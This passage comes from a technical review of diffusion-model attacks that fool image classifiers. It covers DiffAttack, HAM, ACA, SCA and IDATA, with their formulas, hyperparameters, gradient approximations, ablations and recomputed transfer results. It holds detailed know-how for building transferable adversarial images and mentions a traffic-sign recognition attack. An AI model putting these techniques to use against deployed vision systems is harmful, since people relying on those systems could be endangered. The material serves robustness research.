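Raising the learning rate tenfold, to 0.1, increased success on the surrogate to 99.8% and average transfer to 3.7%. But each entry of the latent could now move by about 3, several times its usual spread, instead of 0.3, and the images became badly distorted, with an FID of 147.2 and an LPIPS of 0.508. The team concedes that success at this level of distortion may mean little. The result also shows how much DiffAttack's fidelity depends on a small learning rate, a safeguard that is not part of its loss.

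### A rerun and a correction at every step

Wang and colleagues reran DiffAttack in 2026 with its official code and found nearly the same transfer. The attack succeeded on 60.4% of images on average when transferred from ResNet-50 and 34.5% from Inception-v3, compared with about 61% and 36% implied by the original accuracies for the same target classifiers. FID from ResNet-50 was also similar, at 62.9 against 62.6. But LPIPS was 0.237, compared with the 0.137 Chen and colleagues had reported, and cAdv, which had been further from the originals than DiffAttack, was now closer, at 0.159. LPIPS depends on the network used to compute it, which could explain the difference, but the claim that DiffAttack stays closest to the original photograph is less secure than its transfer results.

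The rerun served as a baseline for a new attack, HAM, whose designers object to changing the latent only once. They argue that denoising then continues without correction, and small deviations grow until the latent no longer resembles anything the network saw in training. They compared the noise predictions for attacked and clean latents and found that the difference grew toward the last step.

HAM pushes the latent at every denoising step instead. After each push it resets the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every channel of the attacked latent $\hat z_t$ to those of the clean latent $z^*_t$ at the same step:

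$$\hat z_t \leftarrow \mu(z^*_t) + \sigma(z^*_t)\,\frac{\hat z_t - \mu(\hat z_t)}{\sigma(\hat z_t)}$$

It also uses no prompt, and applies the self-attention layers a second time in place of cross-attention to the text. In the ablation, this replacement lowered FID from 69.7 to 62.9 but did not improve transfer by itself. The gain in transfer came mainly from momentum and from removing the component of each update parallel to the predicted noise.

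With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, where DiffAttack is weakest, HAM raised average success on unseen classifiers from 34.5% to 56.1%, but FID worsened from 62.2 to 64.7. With the three other surrogates that Wang and colleagues tried, success rose by 4 to 8 points and FID improved by about one point. LPIPS improved with all four. HAM achieves these results with a deeper inversion, using 12 of 30 steps compared with DiffAttack's 5 of 20. The damage that Chen and colleagues saw at greater depth may therefore be due as much to the single uncorrected perturbation as to the depth itself.

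## Perturbing the fully inverted noise: the Adversarial Content Attack

The Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) inverts the photograph through all 50 steps of its sampler, back to the initial noise, and changes that noise. DiffAttack's images were badly degraded at half that depth. Chen and colleagues at Fudan University and Tencent developed ACA to change an image's color, texture and shape together, and relied on the diffusion model to keep the result realistic.

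### The manifold argument

Almost every possible arrangement of pixel values looks like static. Natural photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all arrangements, and researchers often picture that part as a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An attacker who changes pixels independently immediately moves the image off this surface, so the change looks like grain.

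Chen and colleagues assume that a generative model trained on millions of natural images approximates this surface. Each latent then corresponds to a point on it, and a small change to the latent moves the image along the surface instead of off it. Moving the latent in the direction that raises a classifier's loss should produce another natural-looking image, which may differ from the original in several attributes at once. In their examples, the attack changed the color of the sky and the texture of a hot-air balloon in one image, and the shape and color of a strawberry in another.

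Earlier unrestricted attacks usually altered one attribute, and their designers chose it in advance. ColorFool, for instance, relies on a hand-picked list of the things whose color people notice. Chen and colleagues argue that such choices limit the attack, and they set three criteria for an ideal one:

1. The change is imperceptible to people and the image stays photorealistic.
2. The attack can alter any kind of content, such as texture or color, while the meaning stays the same.
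3. The images transfer well to other classifiers.

In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues dropped imperceptibility from the first criterion and kept only photorealism. The shorter criterion describes ACA better, since anyone who compares the two balloon pictures can see that the sky has changed.

Attacks on latents predate attacks that use diffusion models. *ScoreAdv* (2025) traces the idea to a 2018 method that changed the latent codes of a generative adversarial network (GAN), an earlier type of image generator, and notes that the method's image quality was limited. *IDATA* (2026) credits ACA as the first attack to optimize perturbations on the latent manifold of a diffusion model. Chen and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion for ACA because they wanted a generator with enough capacity for realistic images and latents that correspond well to image content.

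The small size of ACA's change to the noise supports the claim about realism. The noise has 16,384 entries, so a random draw has a length of about $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$, give or take 0.7. ACA may change each entry by up to 0.1, so the whole change has a length of at most 12.8. If the change is unrelated to the noise, the new length is $\sqrt{128^2 + 12.8^2} = 128.6$, which is within the ordinary variation of random draws. By this measure at least, the diffusion model still starts from ordinary noise, so it should produce an ordinary picture.

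But an image on the manifold need not show the same thing as the original. A photograph of a dog and a photograph of a cat both lie on it, and nothing in the manifold argument prevents the search from moving from one to the other. *AdvDiff* (2023) raises this objection to GAN attacks, arguing that the generator is so sensitive to its latents that an adversarial latent can give an image with entirely different content. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on ACA, extend the objection to diffusion models in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*. They report that even slight changes to the latent can cause severe drift in meaning. ACA's only hard constraint is a limit of 0.1 on the change to each entry of the noise, although Alotaibi and Ahmed describe its search as "manifold-constrained".

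The argument for transfer is weaker, so the case for it rests on the measurements. Chen and colleagues reason that classifiers fit the distribution of natural images, so examples found along the manifold could be strong attacks. One could equally reason that a classifier should be most accurate on images like those it learned from, which would make errors on the manifold rarer and harder to find.

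### From photograph to altered noise

ACA uses BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, to write a detailed caption for each photograph, whereas DiffAttack uses the class name. ACA then enlarges the photograph to 512 × 512 pixels, and Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder turns it into a 64 × 64 grid with four channels.

The attacker inverts this latent over 50 steps with a guidance scale of 1 and records the path, then runs null-text optimization at the default scale of 7.5, with up to ten iterations per step. This produces the starting noise $z_T$ and 50 tuned empty-prompt embeddings, which together closely reproduce the photograph. ACA keeps these embeddings fixed while it alters the noise, although they were tuned to correct errors along the original path and the altered noise follows a different path.

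Ten rounds of the shared loop follow, each with a full 50-step denoising run. With $L$ for the surrogate's loss minus the penalty for straying from the photograph, the attacker updates the change $\delta$ to the noise as follows:

$$g_k = \mu\,g_{k-1} + \frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_1}, \qquad \delta_k = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_{k-1} + 0.04\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k),\; -0.1,\; 0.1\big)$$

The first formula adds momentum by dividing each new gradient by the sum of its absolute values and adding the result to a running total. ACA sets $\mu$ to 1, so early rounds count as much as late ones. The second formula moves each entry of the noise by 0.04 in the direction given by the sign of the matching entry in the total, then clips the overall change to the bound. An entry can reach the bound in three steps in the same direction, so ten rounds leave time for it to go from one limit to the other if the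 gradient reverses.

Momentum improved transfer considerably in the team's ablation with the vision transformer ViT-B as surrogate. It keeps any single round's gradient from dominating the search, and earlier pixel attacks such as MI-FGSM used it for the same purpose.

In the released code for *Adversarial Content Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), the search runs for all ten rounds, even after the surrogate makes its first error, and keeps the most recent noise that produced an error. The program tests each version of the noise before updating it, so the noise behind an image that fools the surrogate has been updated at most nine times.

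### The penalty and the boundary function

ACA gives the penalty $R$ a weight of 0.1, so $L = J - 0.1R$. The code computes $R$ as the Euclidean distance between the new image and the photograph, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The penalty is called a mean-square error, including in the code, but that would be the average of the squared differences.

This greatly changes the strength of the penalty. Most of the surrogates take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose the two images typically differ by 0.3 per number in the classifier's rescaled units. The mean-square error is then 0.09, or 0.009 after multiplying by the weight of 0.1, which is negligible beside a cross-entropy of several units. The Euclidean distance is $0.3\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 116$, or 11.6 after weighting. Its gradient in this example is also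 about 650 times as large as that of the mean-square error. A reimplementation of ACA that uses a true mean-square error with the same weight will therefore have almost no penalty.

The other addition deals with pixel values out of range. The decoder can output numbers slightly below 0, which stands for black, or above 1, which stands for full brightness. A saved image cannot hold such values, so an attack that depended on them would lose its effect on saving. ACA passes each value $v$ through a boundary function before classification, which in the code is

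$$\varrho(v) = \begin{cases} \tanh(1000v)/10000 & v < 0 \\ v & 0 \le v \le 1 \\ \big(\tanh(1000(v-1)) + 10000\big)/10001 & v > 1 \end{cases}$$

The formula printed in the paper lacks the "+ 10000" in the last line. Without it, a value of 1.01 would become 1/10001, turning a slightly too bright pixel black. With it, the value becomes 1. The code has the correct version, so the omission looks like a typographical error and not a flaw in the experiments.

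Chen and colleagues call the function differentiable boundary processing. Ordinary clipping sets every value above 1 to 1, so its slope there is zero and the attacker gets no gradient for those pixels. ACA's function has a slope of about 0.1 just above 1, but the slope falls below 0.001 within one color level, so the function behaves almost exactly like clipping. In the ablation, adding the function improved transfer a little further, but the comparison was with an attack that did not handle out-of-range values at all, so plain clipping might have helped as much.

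### The skip gradient

To update the noise, the attacker needs the gradient of $L$ with respect to $z_T$. Let $\bar z_0$ be the clean latent at the end of denoising. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{z_T} L = \left(\frac{\partial \bar z_0}{\partial z_1}\cdot\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_2}\cdots\frac{\partial z_{T-1}}{\partial z_T}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\bar z_0} L$$

The last factor is easy to compute because it involves only the decoder and the surrogate. The product in brackets overflows memory because it is the derivative of 50 passes through the diffusion network. DiffAttack differentiates through only five such passes.

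ACA replaces the product with a constant, which the team calls a skip gradient. The derivation solves the training formula for noised latents for the clean latent:

$$z_0 = \frac{z_T}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}} - \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_T}{\bar\alpha_T}}\;\epsilon$$

If $\epsilon$ does not depend on $z_T$, then $\partial z_0/\partial z_T = 1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$. At the noisiest timestep of Stable Diffusion, the signal level $\bar\alpha_T$ is about 0.0047, so the constant is about 14.58. With the predicted noise held fixed, each of the 50 DDIM steps multiplies the latent by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}/\bar\alpha_t}$, and the product of these factors is also roughly $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$.

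The weak point is the assumption about $\epsilon$. In training, the noise is an independent random draw and the assumption holds. In denoising, the network predicts the noise from the latent, so a change to the latent changes the prediction as well. At the noisiest timestep the latent is nearly all noise, and the prediction follows it almost one for one. For a single number, the derivative of DDIM's first estimate of the clean latent is

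$$14.58 \times \Big(1 - 0.998\,\frac{d\epsilon_\theta}{dz_T}\Big)$$

If the prediction rises by 0.99 when the latent rises by 1, this comes to about 0.18. The constant is then about 80 times too large. Real latents also have thousands of entries that affect one another. A later attack on road-sign recognition, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), uses the same derivation, treating the noise as fixed.

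The size of the constant doesn't affect ACA, however, because the update cancels it. For example, if a latent has two entries and the gradient at the clean latent is (0.3, −0.1), the absolute values sum to 0.4, so the normalized gradient is (0.75, −0.25) and the first step is (0.04, −0.04). Multiplying the gradient by 14.58 before normalizing gives (4.374, −1.458), whose absolute values sum to 5.832. Dividing by that sum gives (0.75, −0.25) again and the same step. Momentum doesn't reintroduce the constant, because each gradient is normalized before it is added to the running total. The attack code therefore omits 14.58 and applies the gradient at the clean latent directly to the noise.

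ACA in effect treats the whole denoising run as returning its input unchanged. Attackers had already used this idea against defenses that are hard to differentiate. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes the standard version, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, in which the attacker runs the real purifier on the image but computes gradients as if the purifier did nothing.

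### What the approximation discards

The missing derivative contains the information about which entries of the noise affect which parts of the image. Suppose that each of the two noise entries above changes its own position in the clean latent at a rate of 1 and the neighboring position at a rate of 0.5. The true gradient for the noise is then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ -0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 \\ 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

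Both entries are positive, so the correct step is (0.04, 0.04), and ACA moves the second entry the wrong way. ACA's step still raises the loss by about 0.008, compared with 0.012 for the correct step. In a real network, some noise entries will affect distant positions or act with reversed sign, and the skip gradient accounts for neither effect. The skip gradient can work only to the extent that raising the noise at one position tends to raise the clean latent at the same position.

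Jiang and colleagues later tested both kinds of gradient in their own attack, APA. They computed the true gradient with gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the others. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, average success on unseen classifiers was 75.3% with the skip gradient and 88.0% with the true one. Averaged over four surrogates, the true gradient's advantage was 11.9 percentage points. But the skip-gradient version used 50 inversion steps and the other used 10, so the difference may not be due to the gradient alone. They also found that the true gradient became less effective with more than ten steps, which they attribute to the chain of steps being too long.

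The other experiment suggests why a long chain may do harm. In *You Only Look One Step*, Dou, Li and colleagues (2025) differentiated through the network only at the noisiest denoising step and treated the noise predictions at all later steps as fixed. They compared this shortcut with two methods that differentiate through the entire sampler, using each to edit photographs of faces to match a text prompt. The shortcut matched the prompts better, scoring 32.2 against 28.1 and 28.8 on CLIP, a model that compares images with text. It also changed the faces less, with an LPIPS of 0.134 against 0.188 and 0.183, and cut computation by about 90%. Dou and colleagues suspect that gradients tend to explode as they pass back through many steps.

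This only partly supports ACA, because the one derivative that Dou and colleagues keep still carries information about how noise entries interact, and ACA keeps no such derivative. The two experiments suggest that the skip gradient works less well than an exact gradient over a short chain, but that an exact gradient through all 50 of ACA's steps might not have worked any better.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) also inverts the photograph and updates the noised latent, but it avoids differentiating the denoiser by estimating each update from the target's outputs on trial images. This requires repeated queries to the target, which ACA does not need.

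### Transfer results

Chen and colleagues used four surrogate models to attack the 1,000 ImageNet-Compatible photographs, then tested the resulting images on ten classifiers (six convolutional networks and four transformers). They compared ACA with eight older unrestricted attacks. The strongest of the eight were Natural Color Fool and SAE, both of which change an image's colors.

| Surrogate | ACA: success on the other nine | Best older attack: success on the other nine | ACA: success on the surrogate |
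|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-S | 56.9% | 40.9% (Natural Color Fool) | 89.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 54.4% | 40.3% (Natural Color Fool) | 93.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 59.5% | 41.9% (Natural Color Fool) | 88.3% |
| ViT-B | 58.7% | 36.2% (SAE) | 87.7% |

ACA leads by 14 to 23 points, far more than sampling error on 1,000 images could explain. With ViT-B as surrogate, Natural Color Fool came just behind SAE, at 35.4%. Excluding the photographs that the classifiers already got wrong hardly changes the comparison. With the same surrogate, ACA's success would fall to about 56% and SAE's to about 32%. Since inversion alone gave an error rate of only 7.4%, nearly all of ACA's effect comes from changing the noise. The upper end of the paper's headline lead of "13.3-50.4%" comes from a comparison with ADef, a shape-warping attack that caused errors on only 9.1% of images when transferred from ResNet-50.

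ACA's advantage depends on the target classifier. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, Natural Color Fool had a slightly higher success rate than ACA on MobileNet-v2 (71.2% against 69.3%) and a nearly equal one on ResNet-152 (60.5% against 61.7%). On the transformers Swin-B and PVT-v2, it reached only 19.8% and 21.7%, while ACA reached 51.9% and 53.2%. ACA's success rate is also unusually even across targets. With ViT-B as surrogate, it ranged from 54.9% to 64.6% on the nine unseen classifiers, compared with 18.1% to 54.5% for SAE.

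Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for this evenness: the manifold itself determines how well the images transfer, whatever the classifier's architecture, and Stable Diffusion contains self-attention layers similar to those in transformers. The results would also be even if ACA had altered many objects so much that any classifier would give them a new label. The team noticed that the main subject sometimes changes, and suspected that poor captions were the cause. The table doesn't include a control that changes the noise randomly by the same amount, which would show how many errors come from disturbing the image and how many from the surrogate's gradient.

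ACA fooled the surrogates themselves less often, on average, than four of the eight competing attacks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ACA fooled it on 88.3% of images, compared with 99.1% for the color attack ACE, but ACE's success rate on unseen classifiers was only 14.6%. ACA also scored best on automatic measures of image quality and against defended classifiers, though it took about two minutes per image.

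The table compares ACA with eight other unrestricted attacks but no pixel-bounded ones, so it can't show that searching the latent space transfers better than adding noise to pixels. This is the largest gap in the evidence. In the DiffAttack experiments, the pixel attack S²I-FGSM transferred from ResNet-50 with an error rate of 59.1%, almost the same as ACA's 59.5%, although the two sets of target classifiers differ.

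Jiang and colleagues later compared ACA's 2023 figures with those of a more similar method, DiffPGD-MI, which makes a bounded change to the pixels and then passes the image through a diffusion model. When the images were made on ResNet-50, the average success rates were close, at 57.5% for DiffPGD-MI and 59.5% for ACA. DiffPGD-MI did much better on related convolutional networks (78.9% against 61.7% on ResNet-152) and much worse on transformers (30.3% against 52.9% on ViT-B). When the images were made on ViT-B, ACA averaged 58.7% and DiffPGD-MI 44.1%. ACA's clearest advantage is therefore in transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, where DiffAttack also did better than pixel attacks.

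## Making the inversion more faithful: SCA and IDATA

ACA's images often drift away from the photograph, and DiffAttack's stay closer mainly because its edits are shallow. Two later papers attribute these limits to how earlier attacks handled the latent. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *SCA* that an approximate inversion misses the photograph's exact latent, so even a small change to the latent can alter the picture's content. *IDATA* (August 2026) describes two other problems: backpropagation takes so much memory that attackers have had to keep their edits shallow, and part of each edit is wasted on fine detail in the latent that carries little meaning.

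There was already some evidence against the first argument. Null-text optimization had corrected most of ACA's inversion error, and regenerating the photographs without an attack raised the classifiers' average error rate by only half a percentage point, so most of the drift must arise after the attacker changes the noise. A different inversion could still help if it made the picture less sensitive to that change, and SCA's inversion seems to do this.

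### Storing the noise of every step

SCA returns to the older kind of sampler that DDIM replaced, known as DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every denoising step:

$$z_{t-1} = \mu_t + \sigma_t\, n_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the network's estimate of the next latent, $n_t$ is noise and $\sigma_t$ sets the strength of that noise. Generating a new picture involves drawing each $n_t$ at random, but the SCA attacker computes the values that lead to the photograph.

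This takes two passes. In the first, the attacker applies the training formula for noised latents to the clean latent separately for each timestep, with a new random draw every time. In the second, the attacker solves the sampling step for the noise that connects each latent to the next:

$$n_t = \frac{z_{t-1} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Denoising from $z_T$ with these stored values reproduces the encoded photograph exactly, even if the network's predictions are wrong, because the stored noise makes up for any error.

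In the single-number example from the first section, suppose the latent is 1 at a signal level of 0.9, and the separately drawn latent at a level of 0.5 is 0.4. The toy network predicts noise of 0.16, and the DDPM formulas give $\mu = 0.402$ and $\sigma = 0.298$. The attacker stores $n = (1 - 0.402)/0.298 = 2.01$, so the step returns 1, and about 0.6 of that comes from the stored noise. SCA changes only the starting latent $z_T$, so the stored noise adds part of the photograph back at every step.

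The separate draws strengthen this effect. In an ordinary noising process, neighboring latents share most of their noise and lie close together. Separately drawn neighbors lie further apart, so the stored noise has to make up a larger difference. Pan and colleagues note that this noise has a higher variance than ordinary sampling noise and carries a stronger imprint of the image. They took the technique from research on image editing, where it preserves the rest of a picture during an edit.

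They also replaced the basic sampling step with DPM-Solver++, a faster method that computes $\mu_t$ from the network's predictions at two neighboring timesteps. DDIM moves in a straight line at each step, while DPM-Solver++ can follow a curve by using the change between the two predictions. SCA therefore needs only 10 to 20 steps, compared with ACA's 50.

### A detailed caption as a guide

SCA prompts Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a long description of the photograph, generated by LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that also takes images as input. This caption guides both the inversion and the denoising. Pan and colleagues show the effect of the caption on a picture of a cup of coffee. The caption from BLIP-2, the captioner that ACA uses, included only the cup and the heart shape in the foam, and the attacked image looked very different from the original. The LLaVA-NeXT caption also included the saucer,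 the spoon and the floral tablecloth, and the attacked image stayed close to the original.

With no caption, the image hardly changed and the attack failed. Pan and colleagues attribute this to overly strong semantic constraints, which is an odd explanation for a run without a prompt. Guidance may be the cause instead. A high guidance scale magnifies small inversion errors, and it could magnify the attacker's small change to the noise in the same way. If so, much of the attack's strength would come from the prompt, which also protects the content. The team says further experiments also favored richer captions, but one photograph isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

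### Estimating the gradient by trial

SCA keeps most of ACA's search: ten rounds, full momentum, a step size of 0.04 and a cap of 0.1 on the change to each entry. It drops the penalty for distance from the photograph because Pan and colleagues regard pixel differences as a poor measure of meaning. Their formulation of the attack limits semantic distance, but no step of the algorithm computes that distance. Only the cap, the stored noise and the caption constrain the content.

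The larger change is to the gradient. ACA's skip gradient ignores how entries of the noise interact. SCA estimates those interactions by trial, with a method called random gradient-free estimation. The attacker nudges the starting latent in a random direction $u_n$, denoises, and sees how the image changes. With $X(z)$ for the image that results from the latent $z$, and $s$ for the size of the nudge, the estimate is

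$$\nabla_{z_T} J \approx \frac{1}{Ns}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big(\nabla_X J \cdot \big[X(z_T + s\,u_n) - X(z_T)\big]\Big)\,u_n$$

The classifier's gradient $\nabla_X J$ is exact and takes little compute. Its product with the change in the image along each direction gives how fast the loss rises that way, and the sum weights each direction by that rate.

The two-entry example used for the skip gradient shows how this works. The gradient at the clean latent was (0.3, −0.1), and the true gradient at the noise was (0.25, 0.05). Each noise entry moved the matching entry of the clean latent by the same amount and the other entry by half as much. Nudging the noise along (1, 1) therefore moves the clean latent by (1.5, 1.5) and raises the loss at a rate of 0.3. Nudging it along (1, −1) moves the clean latent by (0.5, −0.5) and raises the loss at a rate of 0.2. The average of 0.3 × (1, 1) and 0.2 × (1, −1)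 is (0.25, 0.05), which matches the true gradient, including the sign of the second entry, which the skip gradient got wrong.

Two trials are enough for a latent with two entries, but a real latent has thousands, and each trial requires a full denoising run. Pan and colleagues list their other settings but not $N$. The whole attack runs ten rounds in under ten seconds, so all the trials in a round take less than a second on average. $N$ is therefore probably small, which would make the estimate rough.

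Even so, with ViT-B as the surrogate, SCA with this estimate fooled four unseen classifiers 56.7% of the time on average, compared with 23.5% when it used the skip gradient. ACA had reached about 57% on the same four classifiers with the skip gradient. Pan and colleagues suggest that the skip gradient is less accurate in SCA because of its short sampling run and different inversion. A third version of SCA, with no gradient estimation, reached 6.9%, barely above the 5.8% error rate on clean photographs. If that version changed the latent by a similar amount, disturbing the latent does not by itself explain SCA's success.

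### SCA's success rate and speed

Pan and colleagues report that SCA's average success is three to four points higher than ACA's with each of the four surrogates. But their averages for SCA include the surrogate itself, which is the easiest target, while their averages for ACA leave it out. Recalculating SCA's averages from the individual results without the surrogate removes the lead.

| Surrogate | SCA as reported | SCA on the nine unseen classifiers | ACA on the nine unseen classifiers |
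|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-S | 60.9% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 58.4% | 54.5% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 59.3% | 59.5% |
| ViT-B | 61.8% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

SCA therefore ties with ACA on transfer. Its advantages are speed and its much better scores for similarity to the photograph.

On an A100 GPU, SCA took 9.85 seconds per image and ACA took 125.33, nearly 13 times as long. Pan and colleagues attribute the speedup to their inversion method and DPM-Solver++, but most of it may come from leaving out null-text optimization. Mokady and colleagues needed about a minute to run 250 iterations of that optimization on an A100. ACA allows up to 500 per photograph, which could take up most of its two minutes.

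### Two latents that correct each other

IDATA uses a different kind of exact inversion. It comes from Wallace, Gokul and Naik (2022), in *EDICT*, who wanted to edit real photographs without the errors of DDIM inversion. To avoid needing a prediction at a latent not yet found, EDICT keeps two copies of the latent, $z^x$ and $z^y$, and updates each with the noise predicted from the other. One denoising step is

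$$\begin{aligned}
u^x &= a_t z^x_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z^y_t) \\
u^y &= a_t z^y_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(u^x) \\
z^x_{t-1} &= p\,u^x + (1-p)\,u^y \\
z^y_{t-1} &= p\,u^y + (1-p)\,z^x_{t-1}
\end{aligned}$$

where $a_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}/\bar\alpha_t}$ and $b_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,(r_{t-1} - r_t)$ are the ordinary DDIM coefficients, with $r_t$ again the ratio of noise to signal. The network also receives the timestep and the prompt, which these formulas omit. To invert the step, one solves the four lines in reverse order:

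$$\begin{aligned}
u^y &= \big(z^y_{t-1} - (1-p)\,z^x_{t-1}\big)/p \\
u^x &= \big(z^x_{t-1} - (1-p)\,u^y\big)/p \\
z^y_t &= \big(u^y - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(u^x)\big)/a_t \\
z^x_t &= \big(u^x - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z^y_t)\big)/a_t
\end{aligned}$$

Every quantity on the right is known by the time a line needs it, so nothing has to be approximated.

The single-number example shows the difference from DDIM. Leave out the mixing by setting $p = 1$, and start both copies at 1. Inversion first gives $z^y = 0.934$, as DDIM did. It then uses the prediction at 0.934, which is 0.374, to get $z^x = 0.921$. On the way back, the first line uses that same prediction:

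$$1.342 \times 0.921 - 0.632 \times 0.374 = 1.000$$

The second copy also returns to 1. DDIM's round trip missed by 0.017.

The copies have moved apart, to 0.934 and 0.921, and over many steps they can diverge enough to spoil the picture. The mixing lines pull them back together. Wallace and colleagues usually set $p$ to 0.93, which shrinks the gap between the copies by about 14% per denoising step. Inversion undoes the mixing, so it widens the gap by about 16% per step. Rounding errors grow at the same rate, roughly 18-fold over 20 steps from undoing the mixing alone, so Wallace and colleagues compute in double precision.

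EDICT had a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.015 on 5,000 captioned photographs, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. Encoding and decoding the photographs without diffusion gave the same error. DDIM without a caption had an error of 0.030 at 50 steps and 0.019 at 1,000. With a caption and full guidance, its error was 0.42 at 50 steps, and more steps increased it slightly.

*Exact Diffusion Inversion via Bi-directional Integration Approximation* (2023) notes that EDICT needs twice as many network evaluations as DDIM, and proposes an exact method that needs less computation. *Rex* (2025) makes a more serious objection. It cites a proof that EDICT is a zero-order method, meaning that its error per step shrinks only in proportion to the step size, so taking more, smaller steps does not necessarily reduce the total error. *Rex* therefore calls EDICT "generally unsuitable in practice."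 The objection concerns how closely the sampler follows the ideal curve, and does not affect the reversibility of the steps, which IDATA depends on.

### Rebuilding states instead of storing them

Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal values for every denoising step, so memory grows with inversion depth.

With reversible steps, IDATA needs to keep only the final pair of latents. To compute the gradient, it

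1. applies the inverse formulas to the final pair to recover the pair one step earlier;
2. reruns that one denoising step and records the values inside the network;
3. passes the gradient back through the step and discards the recorded values;
4. repeats this for the next earlier step, until it reaches the latent that the attacker changed.

Only one step's internal values are in memory at a time, whether the run has 5 steps or 50.

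*IDATA* describes its module as "fundamentally redesigned" from EDICT, but the equations and the setting of 0.93 for $p$ are EDICT's. The module's purpose is different. IDATA inverts with a guidance scale of 0 and denoises with a scale of 1, so the network makes different predictions on the way back, and the round trip would not return exactly to the photograph even without an attack. The denoising run itself is still reversible, which is enough for computing the gradient but does not make the reconstruction faithful in EDICT's sense.

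*End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023), which presents a method called DOODL, had already used the coupled latents for this kind of search. It optimized a starting latent so that the generated image satisfies a classifier. *DITTO* (2024), a paper on music generation, points out that DOODL's code didn't exploit the reversibility. The code used ordinary checkpointing, which stores each step's input. According to *DITTO*, this takes four times as many network calls as standard backpropagation. Exploiting the reversibility would require storing only the final outputs, but would add two more network passes per step during the backward pass.

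That addition saves very little memory. For a 224 × 224 photograph, a latent has 28 × 28 × 4 = 3,136 entries, or about 12.5 kilobytes at single precision, so storing one for each of 20 steps takes a quarter of a megabyte. The gigabytes of memory use come from values inside the network, which checkpointing also discards. Jiang and colleagues used checkpointing in their attack, APA, a year before IDATA. A 2023 attack on purification defenses, also called *DiffAttack* but unrelated to the one by Chen and colleagues, kept memory use almost constant by recomputing the run in segments. It handled 1,000 diffusion steps on small images, with run times comparable to those of an earlier attack that could not reach 30 steps. An attacker could therefore probably get nearly all of IDATA's memory saving without a second latent.

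### Confining the change to low frequencies

IDATA's other component restricts the change to the latent's low frequencies. At the chosen depth, it applies a Haar wavelet transform, which turns each 2 × 2 block of entries into one low-frequency value and three high-frequency ones. For a block with entries $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the low-frequency value is $(a+b+c+d)/2$, and the high-frequency values record differences between the entries. The attacker adds $\delta$ only to the low-frequency values and then reverses the transform.

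If a block holds 1, 3, 2 and 6, its low-frequency value is 6. Raising that to 6.2 adds 0.1 to each entry, so the differences between them stay the same. The attacker now controls a quarter as many numbers, each of which affects a patch of roughly 16 × 16 pixels.

*IDATA* supports this choice with images decoded from only one part of the latent. The low-frequency part preserved the overall structure and the shapes of objects, while the high-frequency part held local texture that lost its meaning as the noise increased. High-frequency changes to the latent also left grainy artifacts in the final image, while low-frequency changes looked smoother. However, the restriction applies only when the latent is changed, so later denoising steps can still turn a smooth change into fine detail in the image.

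The rest of the attack resembles its predecessors. IDATA uses Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the class name as prompt, inverts for 20 of 50 steps and searches for 20 rounds with momentum. It decodes both copies of the latent, giving images $x'$ and $y'$ of the photograph $x$ with label $c$, and minimizes

$$L = -J(G(x'), c) - J(G(y'), c) + 2\,\big[\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x') + \mathrm{LPIPS}(x, y')\big]$$

Only $x'$ is used as the adversarial image, but including $y'$ in the loss keeps the two copies close to each other. Because the loss also includes LPIPS, a good LPIPS score is weaker evidence of preserved content for IDATA than for attacks that do not optimize LPIPS.

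### What each component contributes

*IDATA* tested the attack with and without each component.

| Reversible steps | Low-frequency limit | Average success | LPIPS | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 67.1% | 0.162 | 37.9 GB |
| no | yes | 64.4% | 0.143 | 37.9 GB |
| yes | no | 67.3% | 0.159 | 13.1 GB |
| yes | yes | 65.0% | 0.138 | 13.1 GB |

The reversible steps cut memory by almost two thirds. Without the low-frequency limit, they changed success by 0.2 points and LPIPS by 0.003, differences too small to mean much. This is further evidence that approximate inversion does not cause the loss of content, although IDATA never tests a fully exact round trip because its guidance scales don't match.

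In the paper's ablation, the low-frequency limit made the images more similar to the photographs but weakened the attack. The limit lowered success by 2.7 points without the reversible steps and by 2.3 points with them. This contradicts the abstract, which says that the limit improves transfer.

The ablation does not test whether the limit allows a stronger attack at the same LPIPS, which would be one way to defend the abstract. It also gives the two versions different amounts of room to change the latent. With 20 rounds and a step of 0.01, each number that the attacker controls can move by at most 0.2. Without the limit, those numbers are the entries of the latent. With it, they are the low-frequency values, and a shift of 0.2 in one of these moves each entry by only 0.1, so the largest possible change to the latent is half as big. A smaller change of any kind would tend to lower both LPIPS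 and success, so the ablation can't show that low frequencies are a better place for the change. A fair test would compare the two versions at equal LPIPS.

### How deep an attack can go

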